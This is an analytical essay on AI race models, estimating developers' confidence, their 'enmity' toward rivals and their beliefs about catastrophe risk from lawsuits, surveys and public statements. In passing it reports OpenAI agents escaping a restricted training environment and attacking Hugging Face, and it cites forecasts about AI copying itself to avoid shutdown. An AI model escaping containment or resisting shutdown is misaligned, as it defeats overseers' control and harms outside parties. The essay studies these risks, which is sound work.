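An analyst who knows which way a developer's statements are biased can use them as bounds. If a developer tells recruits that it has a 40% chance of winning, it probably believes 40% or less. If it tells a regulator 20%, it probably believes 20% or more. Within that range, the rate at which an extra month improves its chances varies by a factor of only 1.5, so even two biased statements could be quite useful. The direction of the bias may be harder to determine when a statement reaches several audiences. For example, when Anthropic says that its models may soon greatly accelerate its own research, regulators may take this as a warning, while investors may see it as a sales pitch.

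### Musk on OpenAI's chances against Google

Musk's departure from OpenAI in 2018 is a rare case in which private and public statements can be compared, because his later lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward profit put many of the founders' messages on the public record. Musk lost in May 2026, when the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

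In early February 2018, Musk forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his car company, for funding. He added that Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google, and that even then the probability of being a counterweight was small but not zero. OpenAI (2024) published these remarks while preparing to seek dismissal of his lawsuit. It also says that when Musk left later that month, he put OpenAI's chance of success at zero.

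He repeated the point in an email on December 26. PC Gamer quotes him giving OpenAI a 0% chance ("Not 1%") of being relevant compared with Google and its AI company DeepMind "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". The Tech Emails Files, which lists the email among the case documents, also quotes him regretting that humanity's future was in the hands of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive.

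Entering Musk's estimate in a race model as p = 0 would be wrong, because it was conditional on OpenAI staying roughly as it was. He said in the same month that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately, and in March 2019 it formed a for-profit arm to raise that kind of money. The condition therefore no longer held when GPT-4 spent a year at the top of the Epoch index, so GPT-4's lead doesn't show that Musk was wrong.

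Musk also had reasons to sound pessimistic. In February, low odds supported his proposal to bring OpenAI into Tesla. By December he had left and said he would build a competitor at Tesla, so he might have gained by discouraging OpenAI. Field, Robertson and Lawler (2026) describe a newer exhibit, an exchange between Musk and Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video game company Valve. It was mainly about arranging a SpaceX tour and an introduction to OpenAI for the game designer Hideo Kojima, but Musk told Newell, too, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to compete with Google and DeepMind. He had much less to gain by misleading Newell than by misleading OpenAI's leaders.

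OpenAI publicly explained in 2018 that Musk was leaving its board to avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla. The Decoder calls this explanation highly sanitized. Musk did plan to develop AI at Tesla, but the explanation omitted his view that OpenAI was going to lose. The private messages were more informative, which fits the ranking. This is only one case, though, and it doesn't show whether filings are more reliable than interviews. Lawyers also chose which messages to show the court, and might have left out some in which Musk was more hopeful.

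An earlier message shows why promotional statements rank last as evidence of developers' confidence. When OpenAI's founders were planning to raise $100 million in 2015, Musk told them to announce a much larger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless", and suggested $1 billion. OpenAI says that its nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The $1 billion figure was meant to make the founders look confident, so it is poor evidence of how confident they were.

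Testimony about a competitor's position in the race is less reliable than its place in the ranking suggests. In 2026, Musk testified that xAI was the smallest of the AI players, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). That is surprisingly modest for a chief executive, but it may have helped his case. OpenAI's lawyer had told the jury that Musk really cared about winning the race with Google (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and a small xAI makes its owner look less like a competitor using the courts to hurt a rival.

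The oath seems to have made Musk more candid about a question of fact than about xAI's chances of winning. *Under-Oath Elon Musk Seems to Run a Different Company* contrasts his public criticism of Anthropic for stealing training data with his testimony about whether xAI had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. When lawyers asked, he replied that AI companies generally do this to each other, and TIME reports that he seemed to admit xAI had partly done so. Company records could have exposed a false denial, but no record could prove how likely Musk thinks xAI is to win. His testimony is therefore best treated as a lower bound on his confidence, and his promotion of xAI as an upper bound.

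## How much developers and states mind a rival winning

A developer with a poor chance of winning may stay in the race because it doesn't want a particular rival to win. Race models represent this with enmity (e), the loss from a rival succeeding in one's place divided by the loss from a disaster. Suppose two executives think a rival's success would leave them $100 billion worse off than their own success would. One thinks a disaster would cost $125 billion because it would bankrupt the company, so e = 0.8. The other is thinking of human extinction and puts the loss at $10 trillion, so e = 0.01. They are equally hostile to the rival, but only the first would take large risks to beat it.

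### A question that would measure enmity

An interviewer could measure enmity by asking about an imaginary choice. A rival is certain to build a powerful AI without a disaster. Your own project could get there first, but it would succeed only with probability q and would otherwise end in disaster. How low would q have to be before you let the rival win? The rival's success is worth 1 − e to you and your own project is worth q, so if you are indifferent between them:

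e = 1 − q

Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of disaster to keep the rival from winning has an enmity of 0.1. Health economists measure how bad an illness is in a similar way, by asking what risk of death a patient would accept for a cure.

People with an enmity above 1 would accept any risk, so they need a different question. The interviewer could ask them to choose between certain disaster and a gamble in which they succeed with probability w and the rival succeeds otherwise. The value of w at which they are indifferent gives e = 1/(1 − w), so an answer of 20% means an enmity of 1.25. The question is reasonable to ask, since the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" amounts to a claim that e is above 1, and "better Red than dead" to a claim that it is below 1.

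The answers are useful only if people accept the premise that the rival will succeed without causing a disaster. Suppose an executive privately thinks the rival has a 10% chance of causing one, and says she would accept a risk of up to 19% to win instead. Her answer suggests an enmity of 0.19, but once her doubt about the rival is included, her enmity e satisfies 0.81 = 0.9 × (1 − e), so it is 0.1. Executives also have a reason to understate the risk they would accept to beat a competitor, so the interviewer would have to promise them anonymity.

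No survey appears to have put this question to developers, officials or the public. The nearest ones ask Americans about China.

### What surveys have asked instead

The polling company Change Research came closest to measuring how much voters mind a rival winning. In April 2026, it asked 2,702 registered US voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result.

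What this implies about enmity depends on what voters think the rules would do. Suppose a voter expects the following:

| | Without strict rules | With strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| The United States succeeds | 70% | 55% |
| China succeeds | 10% | 30% |
| Disaster | 20% | 15% |

The rules reduce the chance of disaster by 5 points and raise China's chance of winning by 20, so the voter should support them only if e is below 5/20, or 0.25. If the voter thinks the rules would reduce the chance of disaster by 15 points, the limit rises to 0.75. Change Research didn't ask voters for these probabilities. Some voters may also think the United States has no lead to lose. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% of adults said China was more advanced in AI and 12% said the United States was.

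Voters seem to care who wins. According to Swartz, a majority in March 2025 wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's progress. That suggests their average enmity toward China is above zero, but doesn't show how large it is.

America's New Majority Project found that a plurality of Americans thought the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. People's answers depend on how likely they think each outcome is as well as how bad, so someone who sees a 40% chance of Chinese leadership and a 5% chance of disaster could agree even if their enmity were only 0.13. In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious path in AI development, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, according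 to TIME. Even someone very hostile to China could have chosen the careful approach, because the question described it as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries.

Most polls don't require respondents to make a trade-off. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 37% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 10 out of 10. A rating of 10 doesn't imply an enmity of 1, because the top of RAND's scale isn't tied to a disaster. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. These answers rank the two goals, but respondents could rate both highly without giving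 up either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans want AI development to slow down and also want the United States to develop it faster than China.

Conjoint experiments could measure enmity better because respondents wouldn't have to state it. In these experiments, people judge packages of features instead of answering questions about each feature separately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one in which people in seven countries, including the United States and China, judged imaginary regulations that differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, who would run them, and whether they were national or international. A similar experiment could vary who builds powerful AI first and how likely a disaster is. If a Chinese win made a scenario as unpopular as an extra 15 percentage points of disaster risk did, respondents' average enmity toward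 China would be about 0.15.

Researchers would also need to check that the answer is stable. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment in which some Americans read an argument for staying ahead of China and others read about the dangers of an arms race. Researchers could use the same design to test whether a short news article can change people's enmity.

### What staying in the race reveals

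Without such surveys, an analyst might try to infer enmity from the fact that a developer keeps racing. Let q be the probability that the developer's AI succeeds if it wins, and r the probability that its rival's AI succeeds if the rival wins. If the developer drops out, the rival wins, which is worth r(1 − e) to the developer. If it stays, it wins with probability p and gets q, and otherwise it still gets r(1 − e). Staying is better when:

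pq + (1 − p)r(1 − e) > r(1 − e)

The p cancels, leaving q > r(1 − e), or:

e > 1 − q/r

| Chance that the developer's AI succeeds, q | Chance that the rival's AI succeeds, r | Enmity needed to keep racing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | None |
| 75% | 90% | Above 0.17 |
| 50% | 90% | Above 0.44 |
| 30% | 90% | Above 0.67 |

A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival doesn't need any enmity to keep racing. Two developers can race each other without hostility if each puts its own chance of success at 80% and the other's at 70%, though they can't both be right about who is safer. We can infer much more about enmity when a developer keeps racing despite admitting that it is the more dangerous of the two. If it puts its own chance of success at 75% and its rival's at 90%, its enmity must be above about 0.17.

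That figure assumes the rival would be equally careful with or without competition. Suppose the developer has a 50% chance of winning and thinks its presence makes the rival hurry, which cuts the rival's chance of success from 90% to 80%. The enmity needed then rises to 0.25.

The costs of racing can raise the threshold, and revenue can lower it. If racing costs the developer 5% of the value of a successful win and its chance of winning is 25%, the original threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.39. If racing instead earns the developer 5% of that value from products sold along the way, no enmity is needed. Since AI developers have growing revenue and tend to describe themselves as careful, their decision to keep racing is very weak evidence of hostility.

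### Founding motives and hostile acts

The motives founders state in private are ambiguous in the same way. In a 2015 email made public through Musk's lawsuit, Altman said he wanted someone other than Google to develop AI first. He may have disliked the idea of Google succeeding, which is enmity, or he may have thought Google was likely to fail to build it safely, which is a belief about r. Musk's later regret that humanity's future was in the hands of Demis Hassabis could also reflect either. An email would help measure enmity if its writer said how he would feel about Google building AI safely.

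Lawsuits are worse evidence, because a company can sue a rival to recover money or enforce a promise as well as to slow it down. OpenAI and Musk disagreed in court about which of these he was doing. A company may also refuse a rival access to its model for an ordinary commercial reason, since the rival could use the outputs to train its own model, as Musk seemed to admit xAI had partly done with OpenAI's. If the rival is a small customer, the company loses little revenue by refusing, so the refusal is consistent with almost any positive level of enmity.

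### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI said it was worried that a race late in AGI development would leave no time for adequate safety precautions.

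Suppose OpenAI had a 20% chance of beating such a project, and whichever won the race would have an 80% chance of success. If OpenAI's withdrawal and help would raise the project's chance of success to 90%, keeping the promise would make sense only if OpenAI's enmity toward the project were below 0.38. This threshold falls as OpenAI's chance of winning rises, and would be 0.2 if that chance were 50%.

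The promise is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers, because OpenAI decides which projects are value-aligned. If it disliked a rival, it could say the rival didn't qualify. The clause is also no evidence of OpenAI's level of enmity toward projects it considers careless or badly motivated, and OpenAI isn't known to have invoked it.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) published a new list of commitments without this clause. He expected only that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the change to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor.

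OpenAI's enmity may have risen, but there are other explanations. The company has far more to lose by stopping than it did in 2018, and it may have become more confident in its own safety work. Altman also argues in the principles that power should be spread widely and not held by a few companies, which is hard to reconcile with helping one project win. Most race models have no outcome in which nobody wins outright, so they can't represent a developer that prefers that outcome to any single developer winning, including itself.

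### What cooperation in 2026 reveals

Rival developers were unusually receptive to each other's proposals in the autumn of 2026. After Amodei called for developers to slow down in September, Altman wrote that he agreed and supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed "deliberate pacing", and that Altman said no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities.

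These endorsements are little evidence about enmity, because even a developer with an enmity of 1 gains if every developer slows down equally. Each keeps the same chance of winning, and the winner is less likely to cause a disaster. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI makes a similar point about its own proposal, arguing that shared standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind. A developer also gives up little by endorsing limits until somebody enforces them. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The Tribune cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after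 the calls to slow down.

Slowing down alone reveals more about a developer's enmity, provided that it substantially lowers the developer's chance of winning. Suppose a developer has a 40% chance of winning, and that it and its rival would each have an 80% chance of succeeding if they won. Pausing would raise the developer's own chance of success to 84% but lower its chance of winning to 35%. The pause makes sense only if its enmity is below 0.35. If pausing lowered its chance of winning only to 38%, the pause would make sense at any enmity below 0.95.

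OpenAI says its training pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that it didn't know whether other developers had comparable standards. If the pause set OpenAI back a lot, it is some evidence that OpenAI could tolerate a rival getting ahead. But only OpenAI knows how much it thought it was giving up. It also paused after one of its agents had escaped a restricted training environment, so it may have expected the pause to improve safety a lot.

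Employees may mind a rival's success less than their employers do, because they can change jobs and might not lose much if another company won. Constantin mentions an earlier appeal, made in July by 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other developers. A company's enmity may therefore depend on who inside it decides.

### Measures of rivalry between states

Political scientists measure hostility between governments in several ways. Some read diplomatic histories and list two states as rivals in the years when their leaders saw each other as competitors, threats and enemies. Others compare votes in the United Nations General Assembly. They either count how often two states vote the same way or use the whole voting record to place each state on a line and measure the distance between them. Opinion polls are a third source. In May 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for American Compass' *Disfavored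 Nation*, which reports that they see China as a rival or adversary rather than an ally or potential partner.

None of these measures converts into e. If two states agree on 30% of UN votes, their enmity isn't 0.7, because none of those votes is a choice between a rival's success and a disaster. A historian's list usually records only whether two states are rivals, so a pair with an enmity of 0.1 and a pair with 0.9 could look identical. A poll in which respondents call China an adversary has the same problem. Voting agreement also has a single value for each pair of states, but one state can mind the other's success much more than the reverse.

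These measures could still help rank rivals. If researchers asked officials the question about q for a dozen pairs of states, they could test whether enmity rises with voting distance and, if so, use votes to roughly estimate it for other pairs. Without those answers, an analyst can say that American enmity is probably higher toward China than toward Britain, but not whether it is 0.2 or 0.8.

Some writers have tried to judge directly how bad a rival state's success would be. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* considers how a future led by the Chinese Communist Party would affect human flourishing, the risk of war, and the risk of AI escaping human control. To turn such a judgment into an enmity, an analyst would have to leave out the risk of losing control, which is already part of r. Counting it twice would make China's success look worse than the writer thinks it is.

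How much developers and states mind a rival winning also depends on how complete the victory would be. In a comment on *China won't win the AI race*, one reader suggests that China has a better chance of leading in industrial automation, and that this would be less decisive and permanent than one country controlling a superintelligence. The same official could reasonably have low enmity toward a Chinese lead in robots and high enmity toward a Chinese superintelligence.

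A state's enmity can also change with its government. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The gap between age groups was larger, with 56% of people 65 and over holding this view compared with 26% of those under 30.

### Different enmity toward different rivals

Armstrong and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that enmity could differ from one pair of teams to another, and for AI developers it almost certainly does. OpenAI promised in 2018 to help a suitable rival win. Altman argued in *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024) that authoritarian governments with the best AI would use it to spy on their own citizens and build cyberweapons. He had a reason to emphasize this danger, since it supports policies that help American developers, but he very likely minds an authoritarian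 victory more than one by another American company.

A distant rival can therefore affect how a developer treats a nearby one. Suppose an American developer has an enmity of 0.1 toward its main domestic competitor and thinks the competitor would have a 90% chance of succeeding. If the competitor were certain to win once the developer dropped out, the developer should keep racing only if its own chance of success were above 81%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a Chinese developer would win instead. If the American developer has an enmity of 0.6 toward the Chinese developer and gives it a 70% chance of succeeding, the threshold falls to 65%. The American developer would then accept a 35% risk of disaster instead of 19%, even though its enmity toward its domestic competitor hasn't changed.

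One competitor's enmity can be higher than the other's. In a race with public information, the e in the leader's formula, s = Δ/e, is the runner-up's enmity, because the leader is guarding against being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2, a leader whose enmity is 0.1 has to cut its safety to 0.25 if the runner-up's enmity is 0.8. If the two enmities are swapped, the leader can be completely safe.

American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, so in a model of that race, China's enmity toward the United States matters more than America's toward China. Nearly all of the surveys ask Americans, so American developers have to guess China's enmity, and a bad guess would be dangerous. With a lead of 0.2, a leader that thinks the runner-up's enmity is 0.8 when it is really 0.4 will choose a safety level of 0.25 when it could have chosen 0.5.

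## What developers believe about catastrophe risk

Even a developer that hates losing will hold back if it thinks going faster is likely enough to end in disaster. Surveys usually ask for one overall probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, but a race model must specify how that probability depends on who wins and how careful the winner is.

Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of winning and each put the overall chance of disaster at 20%:

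| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if it wins | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of disaster if its rival wins | 30% | 10% |
| Overall chance of disaster | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of disaster if it drops out | 30% | 10% |

If neither developer cares who wins, A should stay in the race and B should leave it. Yet they would give the same answer to a survey that asked only about the overall risk of catastrophe.

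The overall figure also leaves out how much a developer thinks it could reduce the risk by slowing down. Suppose a developer has an even chance of winning and an enmity of 0.5, and puts the risk at 20% whoever wins. At Gan's contest sensitivity, a month's delay lowers its chance of winning by 1.9 percentage points, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.019 × (0.8 − 0.4), or about 0.0075. Lowering the risk if it wins by d raises its expected payoff by 0.5d, because it wins half the time. The developer should therefore delay for a month of safety work if it expects the work to lower that risk by more than 1.5 percentage points, for example to 18% but not just to 19%.

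### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about how likely future progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

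AI Impacts ran the latest edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the same question had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. They all answered well before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

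Using the median as every developer's belief in a race model would be a mistake, because the least worried developer may set the pace. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. If the heads of five developers held views drawn at random from those answers, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one put the risk at 1% or less.

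One rival that underestimates risk can make a careful leader less safe. In the Armstrong model with public information, a leader with a lead of 0.2 over a runner-up with an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.40. If the runner-up underestimates every risk by a tenth, it is more tempted to overtake, and the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.29 to stay in front.

Researchers who see a substantial risk don't necessarily want to slow down. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked them which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

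### Wording, nonresponse and who answers

AI Impacts gave different respondents different versions of the extinction question. Its *FAQ* on methods describes four wordings. In 2023, the median answer was 5% on most of them and 10% on the one about humans failing to control advanced AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues report that the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction varied from 38% to 51% with the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers criticism of how the survey framed these questions.

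An open-ended question produced a very different result. Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" (Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 10% chance of happening and still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem.

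Wording affects forecasts of dates even more. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but they gave 2098 when asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a gap of more than 69 years between answers to similar questions in the survey's previous edition.

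Only about 10% of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. If half of the respondents gave at least 10%, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Those extremes are implausible, but a moderate difference between respondents and nonrespondents would still matter. If 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and nonrespondents were half as likely to do so, the share among everyone invited would be 28%. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected such a difference in the previous edition, because researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey.

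Self-selected samples can give answers much further from the average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked a similar question of people arriving at a Harvard event on the subject, and their mean answer was 50.5%. The question also asked them to suppose that AI development continued unimpeded, which may have raised their answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their answers were close to the researchers' median, but they aren't 241 independent opinions, since the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing.

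The bigger problem for a race model is that most AI researchers don't decide how fast a frontier developer goes. The AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents frontier developers' staff, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on. No survey appears to have asked only these staff for a probability of catastrophe. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) comes closer to this group, with interviews of 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities, but it collected opinions and reasons instead of probabilities.

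### Questions closer to what a race model needs

A few surveys have asked how the risk changes with circumstances. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. If the world carried on as usual, they thought 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they thought only five would stay above 10% with cost-effective precautions in place, though all 24 would stay above 5%.

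Comparing the two sets of answers shows how much experts think precautions would help. However, "catastrophe" here includes $100 billion in financial losses, which is far less severe than the disaster in a race model. The answers also cover precautions by society as a whole, while a developer deciding whether to slow down needs to know what its own precautions would achieve.

Risk may also depend on how fast AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes forecasts that assume rapid AI progress. Under that assumption, the experts see about a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without it, the median expert expects little change. In the spring of 2026, FRI also asked about an AI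 catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, presents FRI's surveys as the best available attempt at such forecasts. The article's conclusion is that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are worryingly high.

In a survey of national security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. This comparison is close to the decision in a race model, but the answer combines a belief about the risk with a preference about how much risk to tolerate. Someone who sees a 5% risk and would tolerate 4% is in the same group as someone who sees 50% and would tolerate 40%. Evidence that the risk was 3% would change both their minds,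 while evidence that it was 10% would change only the second person's.

To estimate the parameters of a race model, an interviewer would need at least three probabilities of catastrophe from each developer: if the developer wins with its current precautions, if it wins after another six months of safety work, and if its closest rival wins.

### What people at the developers have said

In the absence of a survey, the best-known figures come from public statements by individuals.

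| Speaker | Date | Probability | Event | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI ends humanity | None given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within the next decade |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
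| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction | None given |

Hubinger's estimate appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and Williams's is reported secondhand in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Nanda and Irving gave theirs in a series of interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading developers, which the nonprofit Palisade Research published. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews can't show what a typical employee thinks.

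These people may disagree less than they appear to. If the annual risk of catastrophe is constant, a 10% chance over ten years is the same as a 25% chance over 27 years. Hubinger and Amodei could therefore hold the same view if they had the same event in mind and Amodei was thinking of the next few decades. Williams's figure applies only if nobody restrains the race. If he thought there was an 80% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that the risk would then be 5%, his overall estimate would be 18%. His conditional figure is more useful than an overall estimate for modelling an unregulated race, though it covers only three years and the race may last longer.

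Reports don't always preserve these distinctions. The Los Angeles Times quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade", but the summary at the top of its article uses "this decade", which is more than five years shorter. Other statements have no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk", which could mean 2% or 30%, of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

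Public statements may also understate what executives believe. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, said that executives try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). He also said that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully absorbed the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understood them but felt locked in a race. If he is right, a race model needs a different value of perceived risk for each company, even though both see much the same evidence. But people who leave over safety are likely to remember the most alarming conversations.

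### Why a company can call the risk low

Companies' formal assessments sound much less alarming than their leaders' own estimates. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, rates the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) as "low". A year earlier, Amodei had put the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

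The two estimates cover different things, which could explain most of this gap. The system card is about one existing model, one source of danger and the safeguards Anthropic has in place. Amodei was talking about AI in general, including future models, other developers and people who use AI to do harm.

Suppose a developer thinks its current model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the risk triples with each new model. The fifth model in the series would have an 8.1% chance. If the risks are independent, the five models together have about a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a rival releases five equally dangerous models, the total rises to 22%. The developer could honestly call the risk from its current model low while its chief executive warned of a total risk above 20%.

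The word "low" isn't tied to a number, so readers can't tell from the system card whether Anthropic and its chief executive agree. A rating of 0.1% would fit this explanation, while a rating of 5% for a single model would suggest that the total risk from a long series of models is much higher than 25%. Companies also have a reason to avoid high ratings, which could delay a release or attract regulators. The public may not see all of the reasoning. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's broader risk reports from February and August 2026, the second in a redacted version.

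For use in a race model, a company's risk rating has one advantage over a chief executive's forecast, which is that it applies to a particular AI system with particular precautions. This is close to the safety level in the Armstrong model, except that the company doesn't expect the system it is rating to end the race. Companies could provide more information by estimating the risk from their next two systems, with and without the planned safeguards.

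### Why accuracy about extinction goes unrewarded

Scoring rules usually give forecasters a reason to be honest. Under the Brier rule, someone who forecasts a probability f loses f² points if the event doesn't happen and (1 − f)² if it does. A person who thinks the probability is 20% expects to lose the fewest points by saying 20%. But if the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to lose the (1 − f)² points. The only possible penalty is f², so the best forecast is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Reputation works the same way, because nobody would survive to blame an executive who wrongly called the risk negligible.

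Survival wouldn't disprove a forecast that gave catastrophe a 20% chance, since an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable (Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Her objection is a good reason not to treat these probabilities as measurements of the true risk. It matters less for a race model, which uses developers' beliefs as an input even if nobody can test whether those beliefs are correct.

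One substitute for a scoring rule is a bet in which the person worried about catastrophe gets paid first. Suppose she receives $100 now and repays a larger sum in 2040 if the world is still intact. If she puts the risk at 20% and ignores interest, she breaks even on average by repaying $125. But someone who is short of cash might accept the same terms, so accepting them doesn't by itself show a belief that the risk is high.

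Another substitute, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say. If each group expects the other to reason well, a forecaster's best guess of the other group's forecast is her own honest estimate. But a forecaster who thinks everyone else is wrong scores better by giving the answer she expects from them.

FRI has also looked for short-term questions whose answers could show who is right about the long term. In the spring of 2023, it had 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, spend eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. Participants also estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a nearly permanent collapse of civilization. The concerned group's median estimate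 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The groups could explain each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The best short-term question they found was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years, for which the skeptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%.

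Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk. Their lower estimates don't mean that they now considered unsafe development less dangerous.

FRI has scored short-term forecasts from an earlier tournament, in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests, the superforecasters by more. That is a reason to distrust low risk estimates that depend on slow progress. However, people's accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship with their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores don't show which group to believe about extinction.

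### Expressing ignorance without a single probability

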